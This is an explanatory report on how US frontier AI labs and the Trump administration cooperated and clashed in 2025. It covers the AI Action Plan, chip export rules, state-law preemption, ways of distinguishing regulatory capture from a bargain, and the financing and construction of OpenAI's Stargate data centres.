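# How US frontier AI labs and the Trump administration cooperated and clashed in 2025

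## Who were the parties, and what did each need from the other in January 2025?

Frontier AI labs develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can write, program and analyse documents. In 2025 the American frontier labs were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Donald Trump began his second term as president on 20 January that year. Over the next twelve months, his administration and the labs worked together on data centres, national AI policy and government contracts. They also fought over state AI laws, chip sales abroad, and the limits some labs set on how customers could use their models.

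Observers disagree about whether the AI labs were influencing the Trump administration or the reverse. In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, a national programme for AI policy. *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025) collected responses, including one from Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC, who called the plan "yet another gift to Big Tech". Sorelle Friedler, a contributor to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), had nearly the opposite complaint. She argued that the government was meddling in private companies' design decisions by setting ideological conditions on the models it would buy. Both may be right about different parts of the plan. Knowing what the labs and the administration each had and lacked in January 2025 helps in judging between these views.

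### The labs and their suppliers

The five labs were rivals, and in early 2025 they stood in quite different positions.

- OpenAI had the best-known product in ChatGPT, and a fight on its hands over its own ownership. In February, as Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*, reported, investors led by Elon Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit behind the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, answered that it was "not for sale".
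- Anthropic, a smaller competitor that sold its Claude models mainly to businesses, talked more than the others about the dangers of the technology.
- Google owned much of what its rivals had to rent: data centres, AI chips of its own design, and a cloud business with customers all over the world.
- Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough computing power can then run) and lived off advertising.
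- xAI, Musk's company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, was the latecomer. Musk also headed the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting body.

Training and running these models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Nvidia designed most of the chips. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer and had long supplied its computing power. Oracle rented out data-centre capacity, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, provided capital. Both joined OpenAI in Stargate, the data-centre venture that Trump presented at the White House in January.

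These firms had different and sometimes conflicting interests. Nvidia earned more when it could sell to more countries, including China. Anthropic wanted the government to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China, according to a roundup of company proposals by the law and policy site Just Security. Musk was trying to buy OpenAI while working for Trump, whose help OpenAI wanted.

### The offices

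No single official ran AI policy. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and coordinates science policy among the agencies, but leaves regulation to others. It is small, and Congress gave it $7.96 million for 2023, according to *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (Blevins, 2023). Michael Kratsios became its director on 25 March 2025, according to the dates in AIP's *Michael Kratsios*. FedScoop reported that he was also an assistant to the president, a title that needs no Senate vote and can bring extra status and access. Blevins notes that the OSTP director in Trump's first term did not hold that title.

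David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was AI and crypto "czar", a post Trump had created for him. He was a special government employee, who may serve at most 130 days a year, and he stayed with his investment firm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024). He had no agency to run, and his influence rested on his access to the president and his share in writing the Action Plan. He held the post until March 2026, when he moved to the president's council of science advisers, according to Mitchell's *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (2026).

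The Commerce Department had stronger powers. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which advanced chips can be exported, and to which countries. Commerce also housed the AI Safety Institute, a Biden-era body that tested models for dangerous capabilities.

Three more offices mattered because they controlled how the government bought and used AI. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) brings AI into the armed forces and can sign contracts with the labs directly. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates prices and terms for agencies across the government, so one agreement can give a lab access to many agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the instructions that agencies follow when they buy or use AI. OMB also coordinates the drafting of executive orders, so it can influence them well before they reach the president.

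### The tools

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to federal agencies. It has legal force only where the Constitution or Congress has given the president the relevant power, and a later president can generally revoke it (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). An order can therefore help an industry quickly but not durably. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who liked the Action Plan, said in Iyer's collection that a future administration could easily undo much of the work unless Congress stepped in.

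On 6 February, the National Science Foundation published its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), a public call for comments that committed the government to nothing. Anyone could send up to 15 pages by 15 March, and Brookings reports that more than 10,000 comments came in. Each respondent had to agree that the government could reuse the text in the plan "without attribution". This makes influence hard to trace, since the plan might copy a company's sentence without acknowledgement, though readers can compare the plan with the submissions that are public.

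Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes two forms. In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. In implied preemption, courts infer the displacement, for instance because nobody could obey both laws at once or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Supporters of broad preemption want one set of rules for a national market, with expert federal regulators in charge, while opponents want states to be free to experiment and lawmakers to be closer to the voters. Congress had passed very little law that could preempt state AI laws, and a president who tries to do so by executive order still needs legal authority.

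Procurement is government buying, and a customer as large as the government can change a product through contract terms, without any new law. In Iyer's collection, Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the government has more leeway in choosing what it buys than in telling publishers what to say, but may not use its purchases to punish a company for what it offers everyone else. Each lab also has a usage policy, which sets rules on what customers may do with its models. A contract's ceiling is the most it can pay out, and an agency may commit far less.

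An export licence is permission to ship a controlled item to a particular buyer or country. BIS reviews applications with the Defense, Energy and State departments, and has 90 days to decide or refer the matter to the president, according to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*. For advanced chips bound for China, BIS started from a "presumption of denial", meaning it would refuse a licence unless the exporter produced enough evidence to justify approval. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy advanced chips, according to Visual Compliance's *BIS revises semiconductor export licensing rule for China* (2026). Exporters still needed licences after the announcement. In January 2026, BIS moved from the presumption of denial to case-by-case review under strict conditions, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced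 AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

### The break with Biden's policy

Joe Biden signed his main order on AI in October 2023. It required developers to safety-test new models, Bloomberg Government reported. The Republicans' 2024 platform denounced the order as a hindrance to innovation, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it as one of 78 rescissions and gives no specific reason for revoking it.

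Trump explained why three days later in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his science adviser, Sacks and the national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy. OMB had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The same three officials had 180 days to produce an action plan, which came out on 23 July, a day after the deadline.

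Executive Order 14179 targeted the actions agencies had taken under Biden's AI order, which had already been revoked when Trump signed 14179 on 23 January. People often mistakenly credit 14179 with the revocation itself, as Trump did that December in the White House's order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The order does not mention electricity, building permits, chips or state laws, so the labs had a promise of help but few details. Its only statement about their products is that AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". That phrase appears in the statement of purpose and did not bind any company. It is odd in an order meant to reduce government interference, and it returned in the Action Plan as a condition for federal contracts.

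The Trump administration revoked Biden's safety order at once but took months to act on two other measures that mattered to the labs, both issued in Biden's last week in office. The first was the AI diffusion rule of 13 January. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes it as a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of the largest closed models. BIS announced only in May that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, and even then exporters were unsure whether older controls had lapsed with them, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). The second was an order of 14 January on AI infrastructure, which Trump left in force until 23 July and then replaced with his own, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15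 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

Vice President JD Vance publicly set out the new course on 11 February at an international AI summit in Paris. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, and went on to talk about power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: keep American AI the world's standard, avoid excessive regulation, keep ideological bias out of AI, and make the technology good for workers. More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration on responsible AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

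The labs reacted differently. Adamson and Madhani report that Altman, who was in Paris, dismissed the need for further restrictions in Europe, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity" to deal with the risks of AI and the economic upheaval it would bring.

### What each side needed

The best evidence of what the labs wanted is in the submissions OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent to the White House in March, as summarised by Just Security. They are imperfect evidence, because the companies had heard Vance by then and knew which arguments would please the administration. Their constant talk of China is probably part conviction and part salesmanship.

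Electric power came up in all three. Anthropic asked for 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027, roughly the output of fifty large nuclear reactors, and warned that developers might otherwise move their training to authoritarian countries. OpenAI proposed special zones with tax incentives, faster permits and partial exemptions from federal environmental review. Permits were the main thing the government could offer, since companies could pay for data centres themselves.

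The labs also needed chips, and rules that let them use those chips abroad. Google complained that the diffusion rule threatened "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. The labs wanted the government as a customer, too. OpenAI called federal use of AI "unacceptably low", and Anthropic wanted officials to search every agency for work that AI could help with.

The labs differed on regulatory relief. Google and OpenAI asked for preemption of state AI laws. OpenAI also wanted assurance that it could train on copyrighted material, which it called a matter of national security. Anthropic asked an administration that had just promised less government to keep the AI Safety Institute and give it a firmer legal basis for testing models.

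The administration's first need was investment it could announce. Mintz noted that by 20 February Trump had announced over $500 billion of private money for AI infrastructure and had vowed to use emergency powers to speed up permits. This arrangement suited the White House very well, since the companies would supply the money and the president would supply the permits and publicity.

The administration's second aim was a lead over China. Vance promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States, with American chips. But the government built no frontier models, so "dominance" depended on the success of a handful of private companies.

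The third need, modern tools for federal agencies, is harder to document for January. In Executive Order 14179, Trump ordered OMB to rewrite its two memoranda but set no goal for how much AI agencies should use. Faster adoption became explicit policy on 3 April, when OMB issued one of the replacements, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The labs had called for faster adoption in their March submissions, and the Action Plan did so again in July, with particular attention to the Defense Department.

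The administration had one advantage in bargaining with the labs. Five of them were competing, so it could hope to replace one that rejected its terms, while a lab that wanted American permits or military contracts had only one government to ask.

### Main events of 2025

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January | The Biden administration announces the AI diffusion rule on chip exports | Perkins Coie |
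| 14 January | Biden signs an order on AI infrastructure | Counsel Stack |
| 20 January | Trump takes office and revokes Biden's 2023 AI order | White House |
| January | Trump presents Stargate as part of a push for private AI investment | Mintz |
| 23 January | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 | White House |
| 6 February | The request for information on the Action Plan appears | National Science Foundation |
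| 11 February | Vance speaks in Paris; the United States declines to sign the summit declaration | Adamson and Madhani |
| 15 March | Comments on the Action Plan close | National Science Foundation |
| May | BIS announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule's new requirements | Crowell & Moring |
| July | The Senate votes 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill | Iyer |
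| 23 July | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan and Trump signs three related orders | Iyer |
| 8 December | Trump announces that approved customers in China may buy advanced chips | Visual Compliance |
| December | Trump signs Executive Order 14365, directed at state AI laws | White House |

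## How could one tell state direction, corporate capture and a bargain apart?

A policy that suits both the labs and the White House is poor evidence of which side influenced the other. It may reflect state direction, in which officials set the goal and use the government's powers to make the labs serve it. It may reflect corporate capture, in which the labs shift policy towards their own interest and away from the public's. It may reflect a bargain, in which each side gives the other something it needs, on terms that either might later try to change. Or both sides may have wanted the same thing anyway. Shared interest is the simplest explanation because it requires no pressure, lobbying or deal, so a case for any of the other three needs evidence that shared interest doesn't explain.

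### State direction without orders

The broadest case for state direction is historical. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), when a technology has both civilian and military uses and alters the balance of state power, governments always end up controlling its national-security applications, whoever built it. For example, private companies built the telecommunications networks, but the government later regulated them and then required access for national security. Because this argument covers only national-security applications, it does not settle who writes the rules for a chatbot sold to the public.

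The Council on Foreign Relations' *State Capitalism in America* (2025) draws on Trump's first nine months back in office to describe the government as an investor that took 10% of Intel, a broker that arranged the sale of TikTok, and a "rentier" that charged companies for access to the American market. Earlier presidents had rescued failing firms or subsidised whole industries, but on this account, steering individual firms' investments when there was no crisis was new. Bourne's *Industrial Policy was the Gateway Drug to Cronyism* reports that the columnist Greg Ip called this "state capitalism with American characteristics", and mentions the 15% of revenue from certain chip sales to China that Trump extracted from Nvidia and AMD. Bourne calls it cronyism, a term that could equally describe corporate capture. Most of the examples in both pieces come from chips, steel and mining, so judging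 the frontier labs requires separate evidence.

State direction in the United States seldom takes the form of an order. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that large nationalisations are a thing of the past. The main law Washington might use, the Defense Production Act, mostly makes companies fill government orders before anyone else's. But officials can press a company in other ways, by cancelling a contract, delaying an export licence, or hinting that they might do either. By mid-2026 the Commerce Department had also extended export controls to advanced AI models, according to sources cited in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026).

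The lack of formal commands in 2025 is therefore weak evidence against state direction. But someone who treats every contract and licence as a disguised command can explain anything as state direction. Support for that interpretation has to include cases in which a lab did something it had not wanted to do.

### What it takes to prove capture

A coalition of consumer, labour and civil-society groups answered the AI Action Plan with a "People's AI Action Plan", and called the official plan "written by Big Tech interests". Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), quote that charge and try to map the ways it could be true. They sorted the methods of capture into 27 mechanisms, looked for them in 100 news articles, and counted 249 instances. The most common were shaping public debate and evading existing law. They say they did not measure how far capture has gone.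 Some of what they counted is not influence over policy. For example, a company that stretches copyright law may harm the public without changing any rule.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. For them, capture occurs when an industry repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, and does so knowingly. Anyone who alleges it should:

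- say what the public interest is, in terms that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry;
- show that the industry meant to cause the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A policy can therefore match an industry's wishes without being the result of capture. Daniel Carpenter gives other explanations in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book. Officials may be representing a legitimate interest, for instance, or the public may want the same policy as the industry.

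Some documents that look damning don't meet this standard. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission could be "of great use to the railroads" and would come to see things their way. Scholars have repeatedly cited the letter as evidence that the railroads captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one man, who may have had a stake in the matter, expected. The labs' submissions to the White House are limited in the same way, so one still has to trace what officials did with them.

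The public interest is probably the hardest part of the standard to meet in AI policy. Carpenter and Moss accept two ways of measuring it, the repeated choices of elected majorities or a calculation of costs and benefits. But when Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation was for, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy* (2024), the experts named 14 different goals, including innovation, competitiveness and preventing harm. A critic who cares most about harm and an official who cares most about competitiveness could agree on every fact about the Action Plan and still disagree about whether it shows capture.

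Wei and colleagues also asked how companies influenced policy. In 15 of their 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems and remedies officials discuss. They mentioned direct advocacy, such as lobbying meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews. Companies' influence over academics, who often depend on them for money and computing power, came up in 10, and the selective release of information in 9. The prestige of technology executives and influence through the media each came up in 7, and donations and gifts in only 4.

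These interviews took place in early 2024, under Biden, and none of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence companies had. The counts are therefore a guide to where signs of influence might be found, including beyond the formal record. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of capture.

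### Escaping rules and burdening rivals

People who complain of capture in AI policy can mean nearly opposite things. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter use "corrosive capture" for companies' efforts to escape or weaken rules, and think it is now the more common kind. In entry-barrier capture, established firms seek rules that keep out or burden smaller rivals. Critics of the Action Plan accused the industry of corrosive capture, while David Sacks, the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of trying to raise entry barriers.

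The two charges need different evidence. To prove corrosive capture, a critic has to show that lobbying removed or blocked a rule that would have served the public. To prove his charge against Anthropic, Sacks would have to show that the rules it supported would burden smaller competitors more heavily. That would be hard to show for a rule that applied only to the largest developers.

Most of the experts in Wei's study feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three interviews touched on the use of regulation against competitors, and in one of them an economist said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer suspected that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend more. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that lawmakers who know little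 about a technology turn for advice to the dominant companies, which have interests of their own. A lab could sincerely want safety rules and still profit from helping to write them. Accusations of capture deserve suspicion too, since Wei and colleagues note that some seem to serve the companies making them.

### A bargain whose terms can shift

A bargain needs two parties that can each withhold something. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, points out that private industry pays for most AI development, whereas the federal government funded many earlier military technologies. The Pentagon therefore has to attract companies. Bowne surveyed and interviewed people who ran AI firms and found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules.

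Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggested an explicit exchange. Labs could volunteer for oversight by private bodies that the government authorises, and in return they would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that any national AI project would be a partnership from which the companies profit, because the government would want their willing help.

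Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that dropping safety rules to beat China makes everyone less secure, and that the idea survives because it gives companies freedom from oversight and politicians a simple story. If Abiri is right about the harm, such an exchange could be both a bargain and capture. It helps to ask what the government received, because computing capacity or a useful military tool could serve the country, while donations and future jobs serve the officials.

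The terms of a bargain can also change after both sides agree to them. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how this happens to multinational companies, a pattern that became known as the obsolescing bargain. A mining company can demand low taxes before it digs, because it can still go elsewhere. Once it has paid for the mine, it can't move it, and the host government can raise the taxes.

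A data centre is about as hard to move as a mine, so a lab that relies on one can get stuck. The government can get stuck too, for example if a military command builds its routines around one lab's model and would struggle to switch. Whichever side can leave more easily will probably get better terms next time.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses a similar problem between states, whose promises may stop being believable when one side becomes much stronger, or when its leaders or their aims change. The analogy is loose because American companies can sue their own government. But a company that builds a data centre because of an executive order is relying on a promise that the next president can revoke.

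### Shared interest, and where beliefs come from

Shared interest is easy to mistake for capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the broadcast spectrum. Every major interest group, from listeners to manufacturers, had supported the decision, which kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts. Later writers concluded that established stations had quietly kept out competitors, but Moss and Carpenter report that a closer look at the history turned up essentially no evidence of this.

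AI policy is harder to judge, because the industry may have helped to create the beliefs it now shares with officials. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. Company witnesses tied the unfettered development of AI to American values, and some senators then did the same. This order suggests influence, though the senators may already have held that view. Moss and Carpenter describe "cultural capture", in which officials sincerely come to believe that advancing an industry's agenda is the best way to serve the public. An outside observer can't distinguish this from shared interest without knowing what the officials believed before they met the industry.

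### Five tests

The readings predict different answers to five questions about any given measure.

| Test | State direction | Corporate capture | Bargain | Shared interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it first? | Officials | The labs | Either side, with something for the other attached | Both, independently |
| Who paid? | The labs, in money, lost sales or unwanted work | The public or smaller rivals | Each side gave up something | Each side paid for what it wanted anyway |
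| Who won when the two disagreed? | The administration | The labs | Each won some points and conceded others | They hardly disagreed |
| What did refusal cost? | A lab that refused suffered well beyond the lost deal | A lab could refuse at little cost | The side that refused lost what the deal offered | Nobody had reason to refuse |
| Did all labs get the same treatment? | No, obedient labs did better | No, labs with more influence did better, or the whole industry gained | No, terms varied with what each lab could offer | Yes, roughly |

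None of these is decisive alone. A company that published an idea first may have been telling officials what they wanted to hear, as the labs perhaps did in March. A lab that gives the government a steep discount may be yielding to pressure or trying to win a customer. Unequal treatment is ambiguous too, because the labs sell different things. The answers on disagreement and refusal are harder to explain in more than one way.

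When the labs and the administration agreed, as they did on faster permits for data centres, the explanations are hard to tell apart. The labs asked for help with power and construction in March 2025, and Trump signed an order on AI infrastructure in July, which looks like capture. But Trump had promised faster permits before the labs asked, and his administration wanted to beat China, so it had its own reasons to make companies build. That fits state direction. Companies also invested private money and the government gave them permits, which looks like a bargain. Biden had signed an order on AI infrastructure in January 2025, so two presidents who disagreed about AI safety both wanted data centres, as one would expect from shared interest.

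The tests do not help much here. It is unclear who had the idea first, and every lab could use the permits. The companies paid for the buildings, but people living nearby may have been harmed if lighter environmental review missed problems that a fuller review would have caught. Such harm would bear on whether this was capture, but establishing it would take a separate study. No lab refused, and the labs and the White House had no dispute on this point that could show which side prevailed.

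Disagreements between a lab and the administration are more informative, especially if both stated their positions before the outcome was known. Even these give an incomplete picture, because a lab that expects punishment may give way before outsiders hear of the dispute, and would then appear to have agreed all along.

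## Was Stargate a government project?

Stargate began as a private project. Donald Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, beside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle. The companies said they would invest up to $500 billion in data centres for OpenAI. The government promised no money, and construction was already under way in Texas. The federal government took a larger role later, mainly at a site in Ohio.

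### The announcement

The companies published their plan the same day in a joint statement, SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025). A new company, also called Stargate, would begin spending $100 billion immediately and intended to reach $500 billion within four years. Its first equity investors would be SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman. Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip designer Arm joined as technology partners. OpenAI later also used the name for Stargate UAE, a campus in the Emirates that depended on American export policy.

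The partners did not say how much each would contribute. They were still finalising their "definitive agreements" when Trump presented the company.

The promises about Stargate varied with the speaker. Trump said it would create over 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately", and Son gave himself five years to reach $500 billion, according to Just Security. The joint statement promised "hundreds of thousands" of jobs without giving a date.

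OpenAI (2026) expects a single huge campus in Pike County, Ohio, to create 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 permanent ones. For the same campus and its power supply, the U.S. Department of Energy's *The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio* (2026) gives more than 10,000 construction jobs and more than 2,000 permanent ones. By these estimates, several such sites could perhaps employ 100,000 people during construction, though nobody could have hired that many "almost immediately", and the sites would need far fewer workers once built.

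### What existed before Trump took office

Ellison told the White House audience about data centres already under construction in Texas. He meant Abilene, where a company called Crusoe had begun work during the Biden administration on what became Stargate's main site.

The name Stargate also predated the White House event. In March 2024 the news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a supercomputer called Stargate, which might cost as much as $100 billion. Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. On the day of the White House event, Microsoft said that this arrangement was ending (Nolan, 2025, *What is the 'Stargate' AI project?*). It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could use another provider if Microsoft could not meet its needs. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to find new partners whoever was president.

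S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) describes the White House event as deliberately timed, with OpenAI taking full advantage of the "political publicity frenzy" around the new administration. That seems right. Federal interest in such projects also predated the event, since Biden's order of 14 January had offered Defense and Energy Department land for very large data centres.

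### Did the partners have the money?

Within hours, Elon Musk, who was working for Trump and competing with OpenAI, wrote on his social network, X, that Stargate's partners did not have the money. Altman replied that Musk was wrong and invited him to visit the first site.

Two days after the announcement, reporters asked Trump whether the criticism bothered him. He said it did not, explaining that Musk hated one of the people in the deal. He said he did not know whether the partners had the money, but that they were very rich and he hoped so. He added that the government was not putting up anything, which makes it hard to describe Stargate as a federal programme, even though he announced it.

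Musk was partly right, though he had an obvious interest in the matter. In February 2026, *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, in The Decoder, summarised an investigation by The Information, which had spoken to three people involved. More than a year after its launch, the joint venture had hired no staff and was developing no data centres. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had argued over who was responsible for what. OpenAI then tried to build its own data centres, but lenders would not back projects worth billions from a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. All three companies declined to comment.

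OpenAI went back to its partners and made a separate deal with each. In July 2025 it announced an agreement with Oracle for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity at several American sites. The two companies reportedly share the extra cost if a project runs late or over budget, and the savings if it comes in under budget. OpenAI and SoftBank compromised over a site in Milam County, Texas. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, develops and owns the site, while OpenAI signs a long lease and controls the design.

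The company Trump had announced did not build the data centres. "Stargate" now means a group of data centres that other firms own and OpenAI uses. OpenAI gets computing power without having to borrow to pay for the buildings, and its partners carry more of the risk if demand falls short.

### What the government supplied in 2025

Trump's first contribution was publicity. Nolan reported that Oracle's shares closed 7% higher on the day of the announcement. Publicity is useful to a venture that needs investors, though it did not persuade OpenAI's lenders.

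He also promised to use emergency declarations to help the companies build, and Nolan expected a series of executive orders on energy for data centres. Six months later, on 23 July 2025, Trump signed the main order on permits, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which replaced Biden's order on the subject. He told agencies to find ways to exempt data-centre projects from lengthy environmental review, to speed up the permits still required, and to make federal land available.

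In a less noticed part of the order, Trump told the Commerce Department to start an initiative to support large data-centre projects financially, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives. Any support would have had to come from money that Congress had already provided. Still, the administration had called for public finance for data centres in writing before the autumn, when OpenAI was criticised for mentioning it.

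The order applied to any sufficiently large project, so OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI could all use it. For some Stargate sites it probably mattered less than decisions by state governments and power companies. In November 2026, for example, Texas permitted a gas plant with 620 engines and almost 2.6 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, according to Thomas (2026) in the newsletter of Cleanview, which tracks data-centre projects. Texas regulators had just resumed approving such plants after a two-month pause, and the governor-elect had campaigned on pausing all data-centre permits until new safeguards were in place. GenK's *Siêu dự án trí tuệ nhân tạo Stargate* (2026) reported that in New Mexico, Oracle issued a force majeure notice, a claim that events outside its control excuse it from its obligations, because electricity was delivered late. Faster federal permits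 might not have solved either problem.

### The October letter

On 27 October 2025, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote an open letter to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. His main argument was about electricity. China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51, a difference he called the "electron gap". He asked the government to aim for 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year.

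Much of the letter is about removing obstacles, such as slow environmental reviews and long waits for a connection to the grid. Lehane also asked for money in two forms that are easy to confuse.

- **A tax credit for data centres.** Companies that build chip factories can claim the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit. Lehane wanted Congress to extend it to AI data centres, AI servers, grid equipment and the suppliers of chip factories. He wrote that this would lower the cost of capital and "de-risk early investment".
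- **Grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers.** These would go to American producers of such things as copper, electrical steel, transformers and cables. Lehane suggested that the government start with powers it already had under the Defense Production Act and with the Energy Department's lending office.

He also proposed a federal stockpile of copper, rare earths and other materials, modelled on the national oil reserve. OpenAI had already raised the idea of federal guarantees in its March submission on the AI Action Plan.

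The letter drew little public attention until early November, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, spoke at a Wall Street Journal conference about how the company might pay for its chips. She described a mix of funding from banks, private investors and perhaps government, and said that a federal "backstop", or guarantee, could make borrowing cheaper. Lenders can charge less interest on a government-guaranteed loan because taxpayers take on the risk that the borrower won't repay it.

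David Sacks, the White House AI czar, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier labs, and that if one failed, the others would take its place. But he added that the administration wanted to make permitting and power generation easier.

OpenAI quickly backtracked. Friar said the word "backstop" had muddied her point and that the company was not seeking one for its infrastructure commitments. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States.

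Altman's clarification is mostly consistent with the letter, where the guarantees are for manufacturers, not OpenAI's data centres, but he left out the tax credit. A credit for data centres would have moved part of their cost to the public. Oracle or SoftBank might have claimed it as the owner, but OpenAI could have expected some of the benefit through lower rents. OpenAI had asked the government for help that would make its failure less likely, not for a rescue if it failed, though a taxpayer might reasonably object to both.

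Sacks had ruled out only a bailout, which saves a company that is already failing. The support in Trump's July order would help build data centres, so the administration could offer it and still refuse bailouts.

### How much have they built?

When Lehane wrote his letter, OpenAI had announced six American sites with nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. He said the company was on track to secure the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025, "ahead of schedule". Three days later OpenAI added a site in Michigan, which took the plan past 8 gigawatts and $450 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *SoftBank, DigitalBridge, and Stargate*.

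"Secure" here referred to sites and commitments, which a company can announce much faster than it can build data centers. Even so, The Decoder reports that OpenAI missed its target of 10 gigawatts in commitments from SoftBank and Oracle by the end of the year. It bought computing power elsewhere, including from Amazon and Google.

The best figures on construction come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found activity at all seven sites but only 0.3 gigawatts in operation, all of it at Abilene. Epoch had first estimated twice as much but lowered the figure after a post by Oracle implied that less of the site was running, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. These estimates can therefore be well off even for a site that satellites photograph regularly.

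Abilene then grew fast, and by 1 November 2026 it had 824 megawatts of power for its computers, at a capital cost of $31.2 billion, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Including cooling and other equipment, the facility would draw about 1.2 gigawatts, based on Epoch's April ratio of total power to computing power. That is roughly an eighth of the 10 gigawatts OpenAI had promised, and the cost is about a sixteenth of the $500 billion.

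The second fraction understates what the partners have spent, because Epoch leaves out the cost of unfinished buildings and counts capacity only once it is running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives a current cost of zero for the Texas site that SB Energy is developing, although its first building had a steel frame by March 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* also shows nothing in operation in July 2026. Epoch expects both sites to be complete at the end of 2028, just before the original four years run out. The New Mexico site was still under construction in September, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Mark (2026) reports in *SoftBank pulls the plug on Lordstown’s giant data center dream* that SoftBank has abandoned a site at Lordstown, Ohio, but this is a post on a market blog and thin evidence.

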